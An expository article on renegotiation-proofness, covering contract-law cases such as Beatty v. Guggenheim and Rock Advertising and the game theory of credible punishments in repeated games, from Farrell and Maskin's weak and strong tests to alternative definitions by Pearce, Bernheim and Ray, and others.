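# Renegotiation-proofness and the limits of binding commitment

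## What renegotiation is and why it weakens commitments

A commitment is a restriction on one's own future choices that others can rely on. Contracts, treaties, loans and threats of punishment all depend on one party giving up a freedom today so that another will act on the promise. Renegotiation means replacing an agreed plan or contract with another by the consent of all its parties. It can weaken commitments even though nobody has to accept a change for the worse. Some promises influence behaviour only because carrying them out would hurt everyone concerned, and once they can no longer influence it, everyone may prefer to drop them. People who foresee this will not take the promise seriously. Since the 1980s, economists, game theorists and lawyers have tried to work out which commitments survive this problem.

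The law gives limited help to parties who want to rule out renegotiation. The best-known case is *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co* (1919). A mining company had sent its employee Beatty to the Yukon to examine some claims. His contract barred him from taking an interest in any similar business and required any waiver or change of its terms to be in a signed writing. Beatty and a partner bought rights in other claims that the company's project needed. The president and the general manager consented, but only orally. Years later, after buying the claims, the company invoked the contract to take Beatty's profit. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals wrote that "the clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other," and the court voted five to two to let Beatty keep $27,300 and 5,460 shares.

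That clause governed only the form of a change. Economists sometimes cite the case as if the court had struck down a ban on all changes, as Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026) do in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*. Cardozo's reasoning does extend to such a ban, because he thought no self-imposed limit could destroy two people's power to contract again. The Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, adopts the same principle. But courts have rarely had to consider a total ban. In *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, Davis (2006) found no reported English or American case in which anyone had asked a court to enforce one in a two-party contract.

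English courts are now more willing to enforce the narrower kind of clause, which requires changes to be in signed writing. Lord Sumption (2018) gave the UK Supreme Court's main judgment in *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited*, against a tenant who owed more than £12,000 and had agreed a later payment schedule by telephone. The new schedule was invalid because the licence required signed writing. Lord Briggs reached the same result on narrower grounds, holding that such a clause binds the parties until they all agree to drop it. Even on Lord Sumption's stricter view, a signed document would have been enough to change the schedule, so parties can make renegotiation more formal but cannot rule it out.

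### A penalty that both parties would waive

A party reneges when it departs from the plan without the other's consent, whereas renegotiation requires both parties to agree. Lawyers have traditionally seen contracts as protection against reneging. Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argued that the parties may also want protection against their own later agreement to change the plan. A device that prevents reneging does not necessarily prevent renegotiation.

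Suppose two firms share a warehouse. Each earns 30 in a season if neither steals from the shared stock. Stealing brings the thief 10 and costs the other firm 20. The firms therefore hire a manager with standing orders to lock the building for part of the season if stock goes missing. The lockout costs each firm 15, and the manager will end it early only if both firms ask.

| What happens | Building stays locked | Firms agree to reopen |
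|---|---|---|
| Neither steals | no lock; 30 each | no lock; 30 each |
| One steals | thief 25, victim −5 | thief 40, victim 10 |
| Both steal | 5 each | 20 each |

The lock fully prevents reneging, because neither firm can open the building alone. If the other firm is honest and the lock is certain, a firm gets 25 from stealing and 30 from honesty, so two honest firms have no reason to start stealing. But if one steals anyway, reopening the building would raise the thief's payoff from 25 to 40 and the victim's from −5 to 10. Reopening strictly Pareto-dominates the lock, meaning that every party does better under it, so they ask the manager to reopen. A firm that expects this compares 40 from stealing with 30 from honesty, and steals. The other firm reasons the same way, and they end up with 20 each. A similar problem affects the damages that commercial parties fix in advance for a breach.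 Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, observe that the parties often have reason to renegotiate such clauses once a breach has triggered them.

Whether the lock is a good idea therefore depends on when one judges it. Ex ante, before the firms have acted or learned anything, both would choose a lock that nobody could open, since it secures 30 each instead of 20. Ex post, after a theft, the same lock is pure waste. An arrangement is efficient at a given moment if no feasible alternative would then make every party better off, so the same arrangement can be efficient ex ante and inefficient ex post. Davis finds that in every setting where parties might want an unchangeable contract, they must bind themselves to inefficient behaviour later to get efficient behaviour early. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of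 Asymmetric Information*, give an everyday example. A teacher announces a test for Tuesday so that the pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the studying is done and everyone would be happier without the test, but pupils who expect the teacher to cancel it may not study.

Economists distinguish three degrees of commitment, which the manager's orders can illustrate. With full commitment, the terms cannot change, and the building stays locked no matter what the firms ask. With commitment and renegotiation, the terms can change only if both firms agree, as in the table. With no commitment, the firms set new terms each period, so last season's orders don't bind anyone and either firm can insist on opening the door.

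The lower two grades differ in what the victim can charge, though the building reopens in both. When reopening needs the victim's consent, the victim can ask a price for it, and the thief would pay up to 15 to escape the lock. Any price above 10 exceeds the gain from theft, so theft is still deterred. If the two split the benefit of reopening equally, the price is zero and deterrence fails. With no commitment, the victim has no right of consent to charge for. For Attar and colleagues, the defining feature of renegotiation is that a party keeps its rights under the old terms until it accepts new ones. The value of those rights varies a good deal. Hart and Tirole, in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988), compared a series of short-term contracts with a long-term contract open to renegotiation. They found that the best long-term contract of that kind is closely related to the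 outcome for a seller of durable goods who cannot commit at all.

The firms choose a wasteful penalty that falls on both of them because the manager, who can only count the stock, can establish that somebody stole but not who. Each firm knows whether it stole, and so knows whether the other did. The thief's identity is therefore observable (the parties know it) but not verifiable (they cannot prove it to a court or other enforcer). If it were verifiable, a fine of 15, paid by the thief to the victim, would deter theft just as well, and the victim would not want to waive it.

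Judges face the same gap when they decide which changes to a contract to uphold. Holden and Malani discuss a crew hired in San Francisco to fish for salmon in Alaska at $50 for the season plus two cents a fish. Once in Alaska, the men refused to work for less than $100 plus the two cents, and the employer agreed. The trial court upheld the higher pay, but the appeal court reversed that decision in 1902. The men may have found the work harder than they had reason to expect, or they may have practised hold-up, exploiting what the employer had already sunk into the voyage. Later research found evidence for both explanations.

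### Threats without an enforcer

Many commitments have no manager or court behind them, and rest on what the parties will do to each other later. Take the manager away and let the two firms share the warehouse season after season, without end. They might agree that both will stay honest until somebody steals, and that both will steal in every season after that. Whether the threat deters depends on the discount factor, written δ: the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. Honesty is worth 30 every season. Theft brings 40 once and 20 a season from then on. Honesty is at least as good when

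30/(1 − δ) ≥ 40 + 20δ/(1 − δ),

which holds whenever δ is at least one half.

Neither firm would back out of the punishment alone, because a firm that turned honest while the other went on stealing would get 10 instead of 20. The plan is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone, after any history of play. For a long time game theorists took this as the test of a credible threat. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) object that it covers only lone departures. After a theft, the two firms face a continuation equilibrium (the part of the equilibrium that remains after a given history) worth 20 a season to each, while the one they have just left was worth 30. If they can talk, both gain by agreeing to go back. But then the thief gets 40 in the season of the theft and 30 a season afterwards, which is 10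 more than honesty would have earned, however patient the firms are.

Firms that forgive every theft will face theft every season, so they can't actually get the return to 30 that made forgiveness attractive. Farrell and Maskin wanted a definition under which threats are consistent with hopes of reconciliation. They call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuation equilibria strictly Pareto-dominates another, and strongly renegotiation-proof if, in addition, no other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium strictly dominates any of them. The plan of endless mutual theft fails even the weak test. A punishment that hurts the thief and rewards the victim could pass, for the same reason that the fine survives renegotiation and the lock does not.

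### Whether parties should be able to bind themselves

Dewatripont and Maskin argue that when a contract already covers every contingency that the available information allows, renegotiation can never help, because the parties could have written the improved outcome into the original. It can hurt, because what the parties want changes as information arrives and as they make decisions they cannot reverse. For example, a worker who dislikes risk may be paid by results to encourage effort. After the effort is made, but before the results are in, linking pay to results can no longer affect effort and only exposes the worker to risk. An employer who does not mind risk can then offer a fixed sum slightly below the contract's average pay, and both gain. But a worker who expects that offer will make only the minimum effort.

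Real contracts do not cover every contingency. Davis imagines a software developer whose bonus depends on visits to a client's website. The developer and client might want to suspend the bonus scheme in an unusually severe recession, yet be unable to define one in advance. If they could not change the contract, the scheme would stay in force. This possibility gives parties a good reason to keep their contracts open to change, but it does little to justify courts in refusing to enforce a ban on changes. As Schmitz (2005) points out in *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?*, parties who want flexibility can leave the ban out.

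Schmitz defends the courts on other grounds. In the model, a worker without savings does a job in two stages, and the employer cannot see how hard the worker tries. Suppose a success is worth 4 in each stage, effort costs the worker 1, and the chance of success is 75 per cent with effort and 25 per cent without. If courts enforced a ban on renegotiation, the employer would do best to rule out any second-stage bonus after a first-stage failure. The worker would then gain more from an early success, so the employer could offer a smaller bonus for it, but after a failure the worker would make no effort, even though it would be worth its cost. The employer would expect 3.25 and the worker 0.5. Without an enforceable ban, the two would restore the bonus after a failure, because both would be better off. The employer then pays for effort in both stages and expects 3, while the worker expects 1,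 so the total rises from 3.75 to 4. This result depends on the worker having no savings, because a worker with money could pay for the job up front, and the two would then choose whatever contract made the total largest.

It is uncertain how much the legal rule matters, because parties may be able to get around it. They could promise to pay an outsider a large sum if they ever change the contract, but a single outsider would release them in return for a share of the gains. Davis instead proposes a trust with many beneficiaries, who would collect the benefits of any modification and whose consent would be expensive to buy. The legal parts are familiar, and widely used financial contracts already combine the key elements, yet Davis found no sign that anyone uses the device for this purpose. Davis thinks the most likely explanation is that few parties would gain much from an unchangeable contract.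 The lack of use is reasonable evidence that there is little demand for such a clause, but weaker evidence that renegotiation does little harm. Parties may be relying on reputation, or on judges to throw out coerced changes. They may also have given up on deals that only full commitment would have made worthwhile, and those deals leave no contracts to count.

Economists can use theory to work out which promises would survive if the parties foresaw everything and bargained without friction. Laboratory experimenters can allow or forbid a second round of talks and see whether people forgive, and whether others exploit their forgiveness. Records of loans, public concessions, sovereign debts and treaties cover far larger stakes, but the parties chose their own terms, so it is harder to separate the effect of renegotiation from the reasons for allowing it.

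## Theory of punishment in repeated games with renegotiation

The two firms in the warehouse cannot deter theft by threatening to steal from each other forever, because both would prefer to forgive. The same problem can arise in a game with only two rounds, as Ray (2006) shows in the lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. In each round, two players can earn 4 each by cooperating, but either could get 5 by cheating while the other cooperates. They can also play a good equilibrium worth 3 each or a bad one worth 1 each, and neither player can gain by deviating alone from either equilibrium. If they can talk only at the start, they can agree to cooperate in the first round and play the good equilibrium in the second, with the bad one as the penalty for cheating. A player who cheats then gains 1 in the first round but loses 2 in the second, which is enough to deter patient players.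 If they can also talk between the rounds, they will choose the good equilibrium whatever has happened, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the first round, and each earns 1 less than if they could talk only at the start.

Game theorists usually assume that players pick one of the better equilibria of a repeated game, presumably because they talk before they start. Farrell and Maskin extend the assumption to talks after a defection, when the players face the same game as on the first day. In their account, players can use the past to choose among several continuation equilibria, but they will not accept one when another in the same set would be better for both. Taken further, the same reasoning would imply that the past should never affect what people do, but then nobody could threaten anything and repetition would not help.

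Weak renegotiation-proofness (WRP) compares a plan only with its own continuations. Farrell and Maskin treat it as a minimum requirement. Every game with a one-shot equilibrium (a pair of actions that neither player would change alone if they played only once) has at least one WRP equilibrium, because the players can repeat that pair forever and ignore the past. Strong renegotiation-proofness (SRP) also compares each continuation with every other WRP equilibrium.

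### Punishment as penance

At first, it was unclear how much cooperation survives even the weak test. In notes from 1983, Farrell conjectured that only mutual defection in every period survived in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986, with a later version in 1989), van Damme disproved this by showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone.

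The solution is a punishment that the victim enjoys. Farrell and Maskin use these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both players cooperate until one defects. The offender must then do penance by cooperating for one period while the victim defects. After that, both go back to cooperating. If the offender refuses, the penance starts again.

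A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 now, and −1 instead of 2 in the next period. The gain is 1 and the loss is 3δ, where δ is the discount factor, so defection brings no net gain if δ is at least 1/3. An offender who refuses the penance gets 0 instead of −1 now, but then has to do it in the next period and gets −1 instead of 2. The gain is again 1 and the loss 3δ. The victim has no reason to deviate during the penance, because it gets 3, the highest payoff in the game.

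Permanent mutual defection deters cheating under the same condition, δ ≥ 1/3. The defector gains 1 at once and loses 2 in every later period, so the loss is at least as large as the gain when 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1. No harsher threat exists, since a player can always get at least 0 by defecting. As Farrell and Maskin (1989) put it in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, their reply to van Damme, cooperation is renegotiation-proof for exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame-perfect.

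The players do not call off the penance because the victim would lose by agreeing to do so. Suppose δ = 1/2, and measure payoffs as a per-period average, with weight 1 − δ on the current period and δ on the average of all later periods. When the penance begins, the offender expects ½(−1) + ½(2) = 0.5 and the victim expects ½(3) + ½(2) = 2.5. Ordinary cooperation is worth 2 to each, so the offender would prefer to return to it immediately but the victim would not. At δ = 1/3, where the players are only just patient enough for the penance to work, the offender's average falls to 0, the same as under permanent defection.

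The warehouse firms could do the same. A thief would have to stay honest for a season while the victim stole from it, so the thief would earn 10 and the victim 40. This punishment deters theft if δ is at least one half. The threat of endless theft would have deterred it under the same condition if it had been credible.

### The condition for a credible punishment

Farrell and Maskin's Theorem 1 extends this idea to two-player games in general. Let v₁ and v₂ be the average payoffs the players want to sustain, each above what that player could secure against a hostile opponent. For any pair of actions a, write gᵢ(a) for player i's payoff, and cᵢ(a) for i's cheating payoff, the most that i could get by changing only i's own action. The payoffs (v₁, v₂) are WRP for all discount factors close enough to 1 if, for each player i and the other player j, there is an action pair aⁱ such that

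cᵢ(aⁱ) < vᵢ and gⱼ(aⁱ) ≥ vⱼ.

To punish player i, the players need a pair of actions that leaves i with less than i's normal payoff, even if i resists as profitably as possible, and gives the other player at least the usual payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pair for punishing player 1 is (cooperate, defect). Player 1 can get at most 0 by resisting and player 2 gets 3, so any feasible payoffs above zero meet the condition. The same two punishments, one for each player, work for every agreement in that game, but in most games each agreement needs its own.

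These action pairs are enough because the players can use them to construct a punishment of the right length. After player i cheats, they play aⁱ for a fixed number of periods and then return to normal, with the number chosen so that i's average payoff from the start of the punishment lies between cᵢ(aⁱ) and vᵢ. Because this average is below vᵢ, a patient player will not cheat, and because it is above cᵢ(aⁱ), an offender does better to accept the punishment than to resist and restart it. Player j gets at least vⱼ throughout, so has no reason to stop. During the punishment, the offender's continuation payoff rises towards vᵢ while the punisher's stays level or falls towards vⱼ, so no stage is better for both players than another.

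The converse is nearly true. In a WRP equilibrium worth (v₁, v₂), let player 1's punishment be the continuation that is worst for player 1, or the one player 2 likes best if there are several. Player 2 must get at least v₂ from this punishment, or both players would prefer to return to the start. Player 2 must also get at least v₂ in its first period. Otherwise the next continuation would be better for player 2 and, by the weak test, no better for player 1, so it would have been chosen as the punishment instead. Finally, player 1 must not gain by resisting. Since no worse continuation can follow, resistance can bring no more than the punishment is worth, which is at most v₁. The first-period actions therefore satisfy the condition, except that cᵢ(aⁱ) may equal vᵢ. This half of the theorem holds at every discount factor, so an agreement that fails this weaker condition is not WRP, however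 patient the players are.

The published proof of the first half contains a mistake about play before anyone has cheated. If a single action pair yields the agreed payoffs, the players can repeat it. Otherwise they must move between several pairs so that their payoffs average to the agreed ones, without ever reaching a point where both are better off, or both worse off, than at another. Farrell and Maskin thought that the players could always do this by combining one of the punishment pairs with a second pair, at which each player randomises independently. Günther's working paper *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (2017) gives a counterexample. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column. The first row holds the payoffs (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the second row (4, 0) and (0, 0). The players could average (2.5, 1) by randomising jointly. When they randomise independently, they get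 (0, 0) too often, and for some punishments that satisfy the theorem's conditions, the second pair does not exist. Other punishments do support (2.5, 1) in this game, so the example refutes the proof but not its conclusion.

Günther at first believed that the original conditions were sufficient. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) later gave a correct proof under slightly stronger conditions. At least one of the two inequalities gⱼ(aⁱ) ≥ vⱼ must be strict, so at least one player must do better than usual when punishing the other. This added requirement is mild, and the prisoner's dilemma meets it because a punisher earns 3, which is more than any agreement covered by the theorem could give. The mistake does not affect the second half of the theorem, from which the limits on cooperation follow.

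### Agreements that patience cannot save

Renegotiation does not reduce the payoffs that patient players can sustain in the prisoner's dilemma, but that game is unusually favorable to them. One player can hold the other to the lowest possible payoff while earning more than under any agreement, whereas most punishments also lower the punisher's payoff.

In a Cournot duopoly, two firms sell the same good and choose how much to make. Suppose that they have no production costs and that the price is 2 minus the total quantity. Their joint profit is highest, at 1, when they make 1 unit between them. If they could not renegotiate, patient firms could sustain any split of that profit that gave both a positive amount. To punish firm 1, firm 2 produces so much that firm 1 cannot earn much by selling. This also lowers firm 2's own profit, which, with renegotiation, must not fall below its normal share.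 When firm 1's share v₁ is small, firm 2 has to make at least 2 − 2√v₁ to keep firm 1's profit from cheating down to v₁. Even if firm 1 sells nothing, firm 2 then earns at most 4√v₁(1 − √v₁). Its normal share is 1 − v₁, and it can earn that much only if v₁ is at least 1/9. Farrell and Maskin conclude that collusion is weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) only if each firm's share is above 1/9.

The limit is tighter if the firms choose prices and all customers go to the cheaper one, as in a Bertrand duopoly. Whatever fixed price firm 2 charges to punish firm 1, firm 1 can charge slightly less and earn almost as much as firm 2 would have. A punishment that gives firm 2 its usual profit therefore lets firm 1 earn about as much by cheating, so it deters firm 1 only if firm 1 normally earns more than firm 2. Deterring firm 2 would likewise require firm 2 to earn more than firm 1. These conditions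 cannot both hold, so with fixed prices only the competitive outcome with zero profit survives.

Firms can do better by punishing with random prices, because the offender then does not know what price to undercut. Firm 2 can choose the probabilities so that firm 1 expects at most v₁ from any price. The best such choice gives firm 2 an expected profit of v₁(1 − ln v₁), where ln is the natural logarithm. This profit is at least 1 − v₁ when v₁(2 − ln v₁) ≥ 1, so each firm needs a share of at least about 0.318, which rules out almost any split more unequal than two to one.

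The Bertrand result depends on small details of the market. Andersson and Wengström (2007), in *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies*, confirm that only marginal-cost pricing survives when firms use fixed prices from a continuous scale. But they also find that when prices come in discrete steps, the weak test removes no relevant subgame-perfect outcome. The case of equal shares shows how this could happen. If firms price in whole cents, an offender has to undercut the punisher by at least a cent, and so earns slightly less than the punisher would have. The punisher can therefore pick a price at which it would earn its usual half of the profit, but an offender who undercut it would earn just under half. This punishment is very mild, but it is enough to deter very patient firms. Since real prices do come in steps, the collapse of collusion under fixed prices is due more to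 the continuous model than to how markets work.

Farrell and Maskin's most extreme example is a version of stone-scissors-paper in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they choose the same thing. If both choose at random, each gets 1/3 on average. They could average 1/2 each by taking turns to win, but every WRP equilibrium gives each of them 1/3. If player 2 tries to punish player 1 by playing stone, scissors and paper with any probabilities, player 1 can pick whatever beats player 2's most likely choice and win with that choice's probability. Player 2 cannot win more often than this, because each of player 1's actions loses to only one of player 2's. The offender can therefore get at least as much as the punisher. Applying the condition in Theorem 1 to both players then shows that their payoffs must be equal after every history. If two continuations had different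 values, both players would prefer the same one, which WRP rules out, so every continuation must be worth the same. The players then have no worse future to threaten and can only repeat the one-shot equilibrium, which gives them a third less than taking turns would.

*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) applies renegotiation-proofness to expert advice. In each period, a minister decides a new matter on which only an official knows the facts. The official's messages do not directly affect either player's payoff, and the truth comes out afterwards. The minister could demand complete honesty, use the advice purely for the minister's own ends, and threaten never to listen again after a lie. This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if both are patient. But ignoring the only expert hurts the minister too, and after a lie both would want to start talking again.

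In any weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) equilibrium, the minister's payoff falls short of the ideal by at least some fixed amount, however patient the minister and the official are, because a punisher must not lose by punishing. A minister who normally gets close to the ideal payoff would have to keep doing so during the punishment, which is possible only by believing the official almost all the time. The official could then profit from lying. The result requires some conflict of interest between the two and exactly one best action for the minister in each state. If two actions were equally good for the minister and one of them hurt the official, the minister could punish the official without losing anything.

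Kivinen and Kuzmics work out a simple case, which can be pictured as a choice about projects. The official wants every project approved, and the minister wants to approve only the good ones. Suppose a third of projects are good. A minister without advice rejects everything and is right two thirds of the time, while one with honest advice could always be right. In a WRP equilibrium, the share of correct decisions can approach at most five sixths. To get there, the official reports honestly, and the minister follows the advice with probability 3/4 and otherwise approves the project regardless, so half of all projects are approved. After a lie, the minister can sometimes reject projects regardless of the advice, but doing this more than half the time would bring the minister below five sixths. An official who calls every project good would therefore still get at least half of them approved.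 For this to be a punishment, the official must get at least half approved in normal times, so the minister has to accept some bad projects in return for honest advice.

How much the minister loses depends on what the minister and the official want. Kivinen and Kuzmics also analyse decisions of degree, such as how much to spend, where the official always wants a fixed amount more than the minister. The minister does worse as the official's bias grows, but never loses more than about a fifth of what perfect advice would be worth. If the official wants as much as possible, greater uncertainty about the facts shifts payoffs from the minister to the official, because the minister loses more by ignoring the official as punishment. Under subgame perfection, by contrast, a patient minister can get the ideal payoff in all these cases.

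The mistake in Theorem 1 does not affect this model, because the official can stay truthful and leave all the randomising to the minister, so the two never need to coordinate their randomising. What the players can observe is a harder question. Farrell and Maskin assume that players observe each other's probabilities as well as the resulting actions, although they remark that they could do without this assumption. Kivinen and Kuzmics call their own version of it extremely strong. Their upper limit on the minister's payoff still holds if the players see only the facts, the message and the decision. In the project example, however, the equilibrium that gets close to five sixths then holds only approximately, for players who would not renegotiate over a very small gain.

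### Efficient agreements and the strong test

The stone-scissors-paper result is an exception that depends on the game's exactly balanced payoffs. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that generic two-player games with finitely many actions have an efficient WRP equilibrium once the discount factor is close enough to 1. "Generic" means that the exceptions are isolated, so a slight change in an exceptional game's payoffs is enough to give it such an equilibrium.

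Evans and Maskin's proof moves along the frontier of efficient payoffs, from player 2's favourite point to player 1's. At each point they rescale the payoffs so that the chosen point is worth zero to both players and no outcome has a positive sum. They then raise some of the payoffs until the game is zero-sum, so that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Such a game has a value, which is the amount one player can guarantee whatever the other does. At one end of the frontier the possible values are zero or favour one player, and at the other end they are zero or favour the other player, so at some point on the frontier zero must be among them. At that point each player can hold the other down to the agreed payoff without getting less than their own, so the inequalities of Theorem 1 hold at least weakly. The rest of the proof shows that in generic games the players can hold each other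 strictly below the agreed payoff, unless the one-shot game already has an efficient equilibrium.

The theorem guarantees that patient players can sustain some efficient agreement, but it may not be the one they would have chosen. The theorem also doesn't guarantee efficient punishments. An agreement can be efficient while everyone complies and still rely on a very wasteful punishment. This waste matters for SRP because, once the punishment has begun, both players may be better off in another WRP equilibrium.

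Farrell and Maskin identify two ways to pass the strong test. The more obvious one is to use efficient punishments. The penance in the prisoner's dilemma is efficient because no outcome is better for both players than one cooperating while the other defects. In the Cournot duopoly, an efficient punishment limits firm 2 to the monopoly quantity of 1. Firm 1 could earn 1/4 by producing against that quantity, so each firm must normally have more than 1/4 of the profit.

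The other way allows waste, provided that the punisher is already getting as much as any WRP equilibrium could give. In another of Farrell and Maskin's examples, two firms can advertise heavily, advertise lightly or attack their rival. If one advertises heavily and the other lightly, the heavy advertiser earns 3 and the other nothing, so they can share 3 by taking turns. If one attacks while the other advertises heavily, the attacker earns 2 and the advertiser loses 2. To punish a firm, its rival has it advertise heavily and attacks it. This wastes the 3 they could have shared, since their payoffs add up to zero. But no WRP equilibrium gives either firm more than 2, so the punisher cannot do better by agreeing to stop.

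The table shows which efficient agreements very patient players can sustain under each standard.

| Game | Subgame-perfect | WRP | SRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | any that gives both more than 0 | the same | the same |
| Cournot duopoly, joint profit 1 | any positive shares | each share above 1/9 | each share above 1/4 |
| Bertrand duopoly, joint profit 1 | any positive shares | each share above about 0.318 | none |
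| Advertising, joint profit 3 | any positive shares | each firm between 1 and 2 | each firm between 1 and 2 |

Patient Bertrand firms have no SRP equilibrium, not even an inefficient one. They can punish only with random prices, which waste profit because the price is usually below the monopoly level. The exception that helps the advertisers does not apply to these firms. When a firm has the smallest share that the weak test allows, about 0.318, its rival can reduce its profit from cheating to that share but no lower. This leaves no slack to protect a wasteful punishment, so once the punishment begins, both firms would do better under some other WRP agreement. But that agreement also relies on wasteful punishments and is open to the same objection. Farrell and Maskin prove that no single equilibrium is SRP for all discount factors near 1. They state the stronger result, that none exists at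 any particular discount factor close enough to 1, but omit its more complicated proof.

Side payments can remove the difficulty. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, Baliga and Evans (2000) show that an SRP equilibrium exists if the players can transfer wealth to each other in every period, have enough wealth, and are patient enough. A payment can punish the offender without the waste of a price war because the victim receives what the offender loses. The Bertrand result therefore applies to firms that cannot pay each other, which may describe a secret cartel but not two parties to an ordinary contract.

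Players may not have good reason to insist on a strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, even where one exists. The strong test rejects a plan whenever another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is better for both players, but that other equilibrium may itself not be credible. Farrell and Maskin accept that their strong test may be too strict for this reason, while the weak test is too lenient.

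Ray raises a different objection, that a plan can pass the weak test and still be a poor guide to what the players should expect. A game might have two one-shot equilibria, one better for player 1 and one better for player 2, and a third outcome that is much better for both but tempts them to cheat. Repeating either equilibrium for ever passes the weak test, and neither is better for both players than the other. But if the players expect to play some mixture of the two from tomorrow, each can threaten the other with the less favourable one, and this may be enough to sustain the much better outcome today. Their expectations would then support an outcome that both prefer to the mixture they expect. Bernheim and Ray, Pearce and others have proposed definitions that deal with such cases in different ways. Defining renegotiation-proofness is harder still with three or more players, because some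 of them could renegotiate without the rest.

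## Competing theories of what players can renegotiate to

The weak test (WRP) rejects a punishment whenever another part of the same agreement would be better for both players. It rests on an assumption in Farrell and Maskin's theory that the players leave a plan only if both consent, and that if one refuses, the plan continues as before. Once they have left it, it has no force, and neither can bring it back alone. When an offender suggests calling off a punishment, the victim therefore only has to compare the punishment with the new plan.

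Other theorists think this comparison is too simple. The new plan may not last if it depends on the same kind of punishment as the old one. The victim might be able to accept it and later insist on the old terms. Refusing might bring the victim something better than either plan. Each of these possibilities changes which threats are credible.

### Comparing one agreement with another

Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, arrived at the weak test independently of Farrell and Maskin and call it internal consistency. But they strengthen it differently, by letting players question the plan they are tempted to switch to.

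Suppose that one agreement leaves two players with payoffs of (5, 2) or (1, 4), depending on who cheated last, and that another leaves them with (4, 1) or (2, 5). Players at (4, 1) would both gain by switching to the first agreement at (5, 2), and players at (1, 4) would both gain by switching to the second at (2, 5), so both agreements fail the strong test (SRP). Bernheim and Ray say that one agreement dominates another if it offers both players such an improvement, either directly or through a chain of other agreements. They call an agreement consistent if it dominates every agreement that dominates it. If these are the only two agreements, both are consistent because each dominates the other.

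Players at (4, 1) might stay where they are because they doubt the other agreement would last. Farrell and Maskin think this doubt may be unconvincing, especially when the other agreement is itself consistent. Bernheim and Ray's definition has the advantage that a consistent set of agreements always exists, whereas patient Bertrand duopolists have no SRP equilibrium. But their definition can produce odd predictions. In some versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, only cyclic behaviour is consistent when players are moderately patient.

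Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, drops the weak test and allows punishments that are worse for both players than the rest of the plan. Suppose the two firms in the warehouse, with a discount factor of 0.9, agree to be honest and to punish any theft by stealing from each other for a while before returning to honesty. After a theft, both would like to skip the punishment and return to honesty immediately. But they can sustain honesty only if they would punish the next theft, and they would want to skip that punishment too. Pearce therefore assumes that players won't renegotiate to a plan if they would later want to abandon its punishments and start the same plan again.

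The firms can still object that a milder punishment would have worked. A theft brings in 10. One season of mutual theft costs the thief 10 in the following season, which is worth only 9 at the time of the theft and does not quite deter it. A second season costs a further 8.1, much more than necessary. The firms could switch to a plan with one certain season of mutual theft and about a one-in-eight chance of another. They cannot make the same objection to that plan, because any milder punishment of this kind would fail to deter theft. A short punishment matters less to more patient firms, and Pearce shows that the loss from renegotiation vanishes as the discount factor approaches 1.

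Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993), in *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, apply a similar idea to games whose players have identical positions and equal bargaining power. A player can credibly object to a low payoff if some other self-enforcing agreement would never give anyone so little, whatever happened. Under modest assumptions, the agreements that survive are strongly symmetric, meaning that the players behave alike after every history. Victim and offender therefore suffer equally, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma penance.

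Farrell and Maskin look for a punishment that one of the players wants to carry out, while Pearce and his colleagues conclude that players will accept a punishment neither of them likes if no agreement could work with a milder one. Pearce's approach requires more of the players, who must recognize that forgiving one violation would mean forgiving them all.

### Games with a last round

When a game has a known end, theorists can avoid much of this circularity by working backwards. In the last round, the players discard any one-shot equilibrium if another is strictly better for both. The remaining equilibria serve as rewards and punishments for the round before, where the players apply the same test to their plans for the rest of the game. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, found that as the game gets longer, the surviving payoffs approach either a single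 point or a connected part of the efficient frontier. According to Farrell and Maskin, efficiency is the usual case.

Cooperation can break down at regular intervals along the way, as in an example Ray gives. A borrower can put a loan into a good project or a bad one. The lender earns the same interest on either and decides which one the borrower may use. Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent, the penalty for default is 110, and the borrower's net return is 32 per cent on the good project and 10 per cent on the bad one. The bad project can take a loan of at most 110.

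In the last round, the lender can safely lend 100, because the borrower will owe 110, which is no more than the penalty. In the round before, the lender can also threaten to allow only the bad project next time. That would cost the borrower 22, so the lender can raise the loan to 120, on which the borrower owes 132. The threat survives renegotiation because the lender earns the same from both projects and so gains nothing by relenting.

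One round earlier, the threat fails because the next loan is due to be 120, which is more than the bad project can absorb. The lender would lose some interest too if they used the bad project, so both parties would prefer the good one whatever the borrower had done. That leaves only the penalty, and the loan falls back to 100. In the round before that, the next loan is small enough for the threat to work again. The loan therefore alternates between 120 and 100 until the end, although the projects and the two parties stay the same.

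### Norms that outlast a renegotiation

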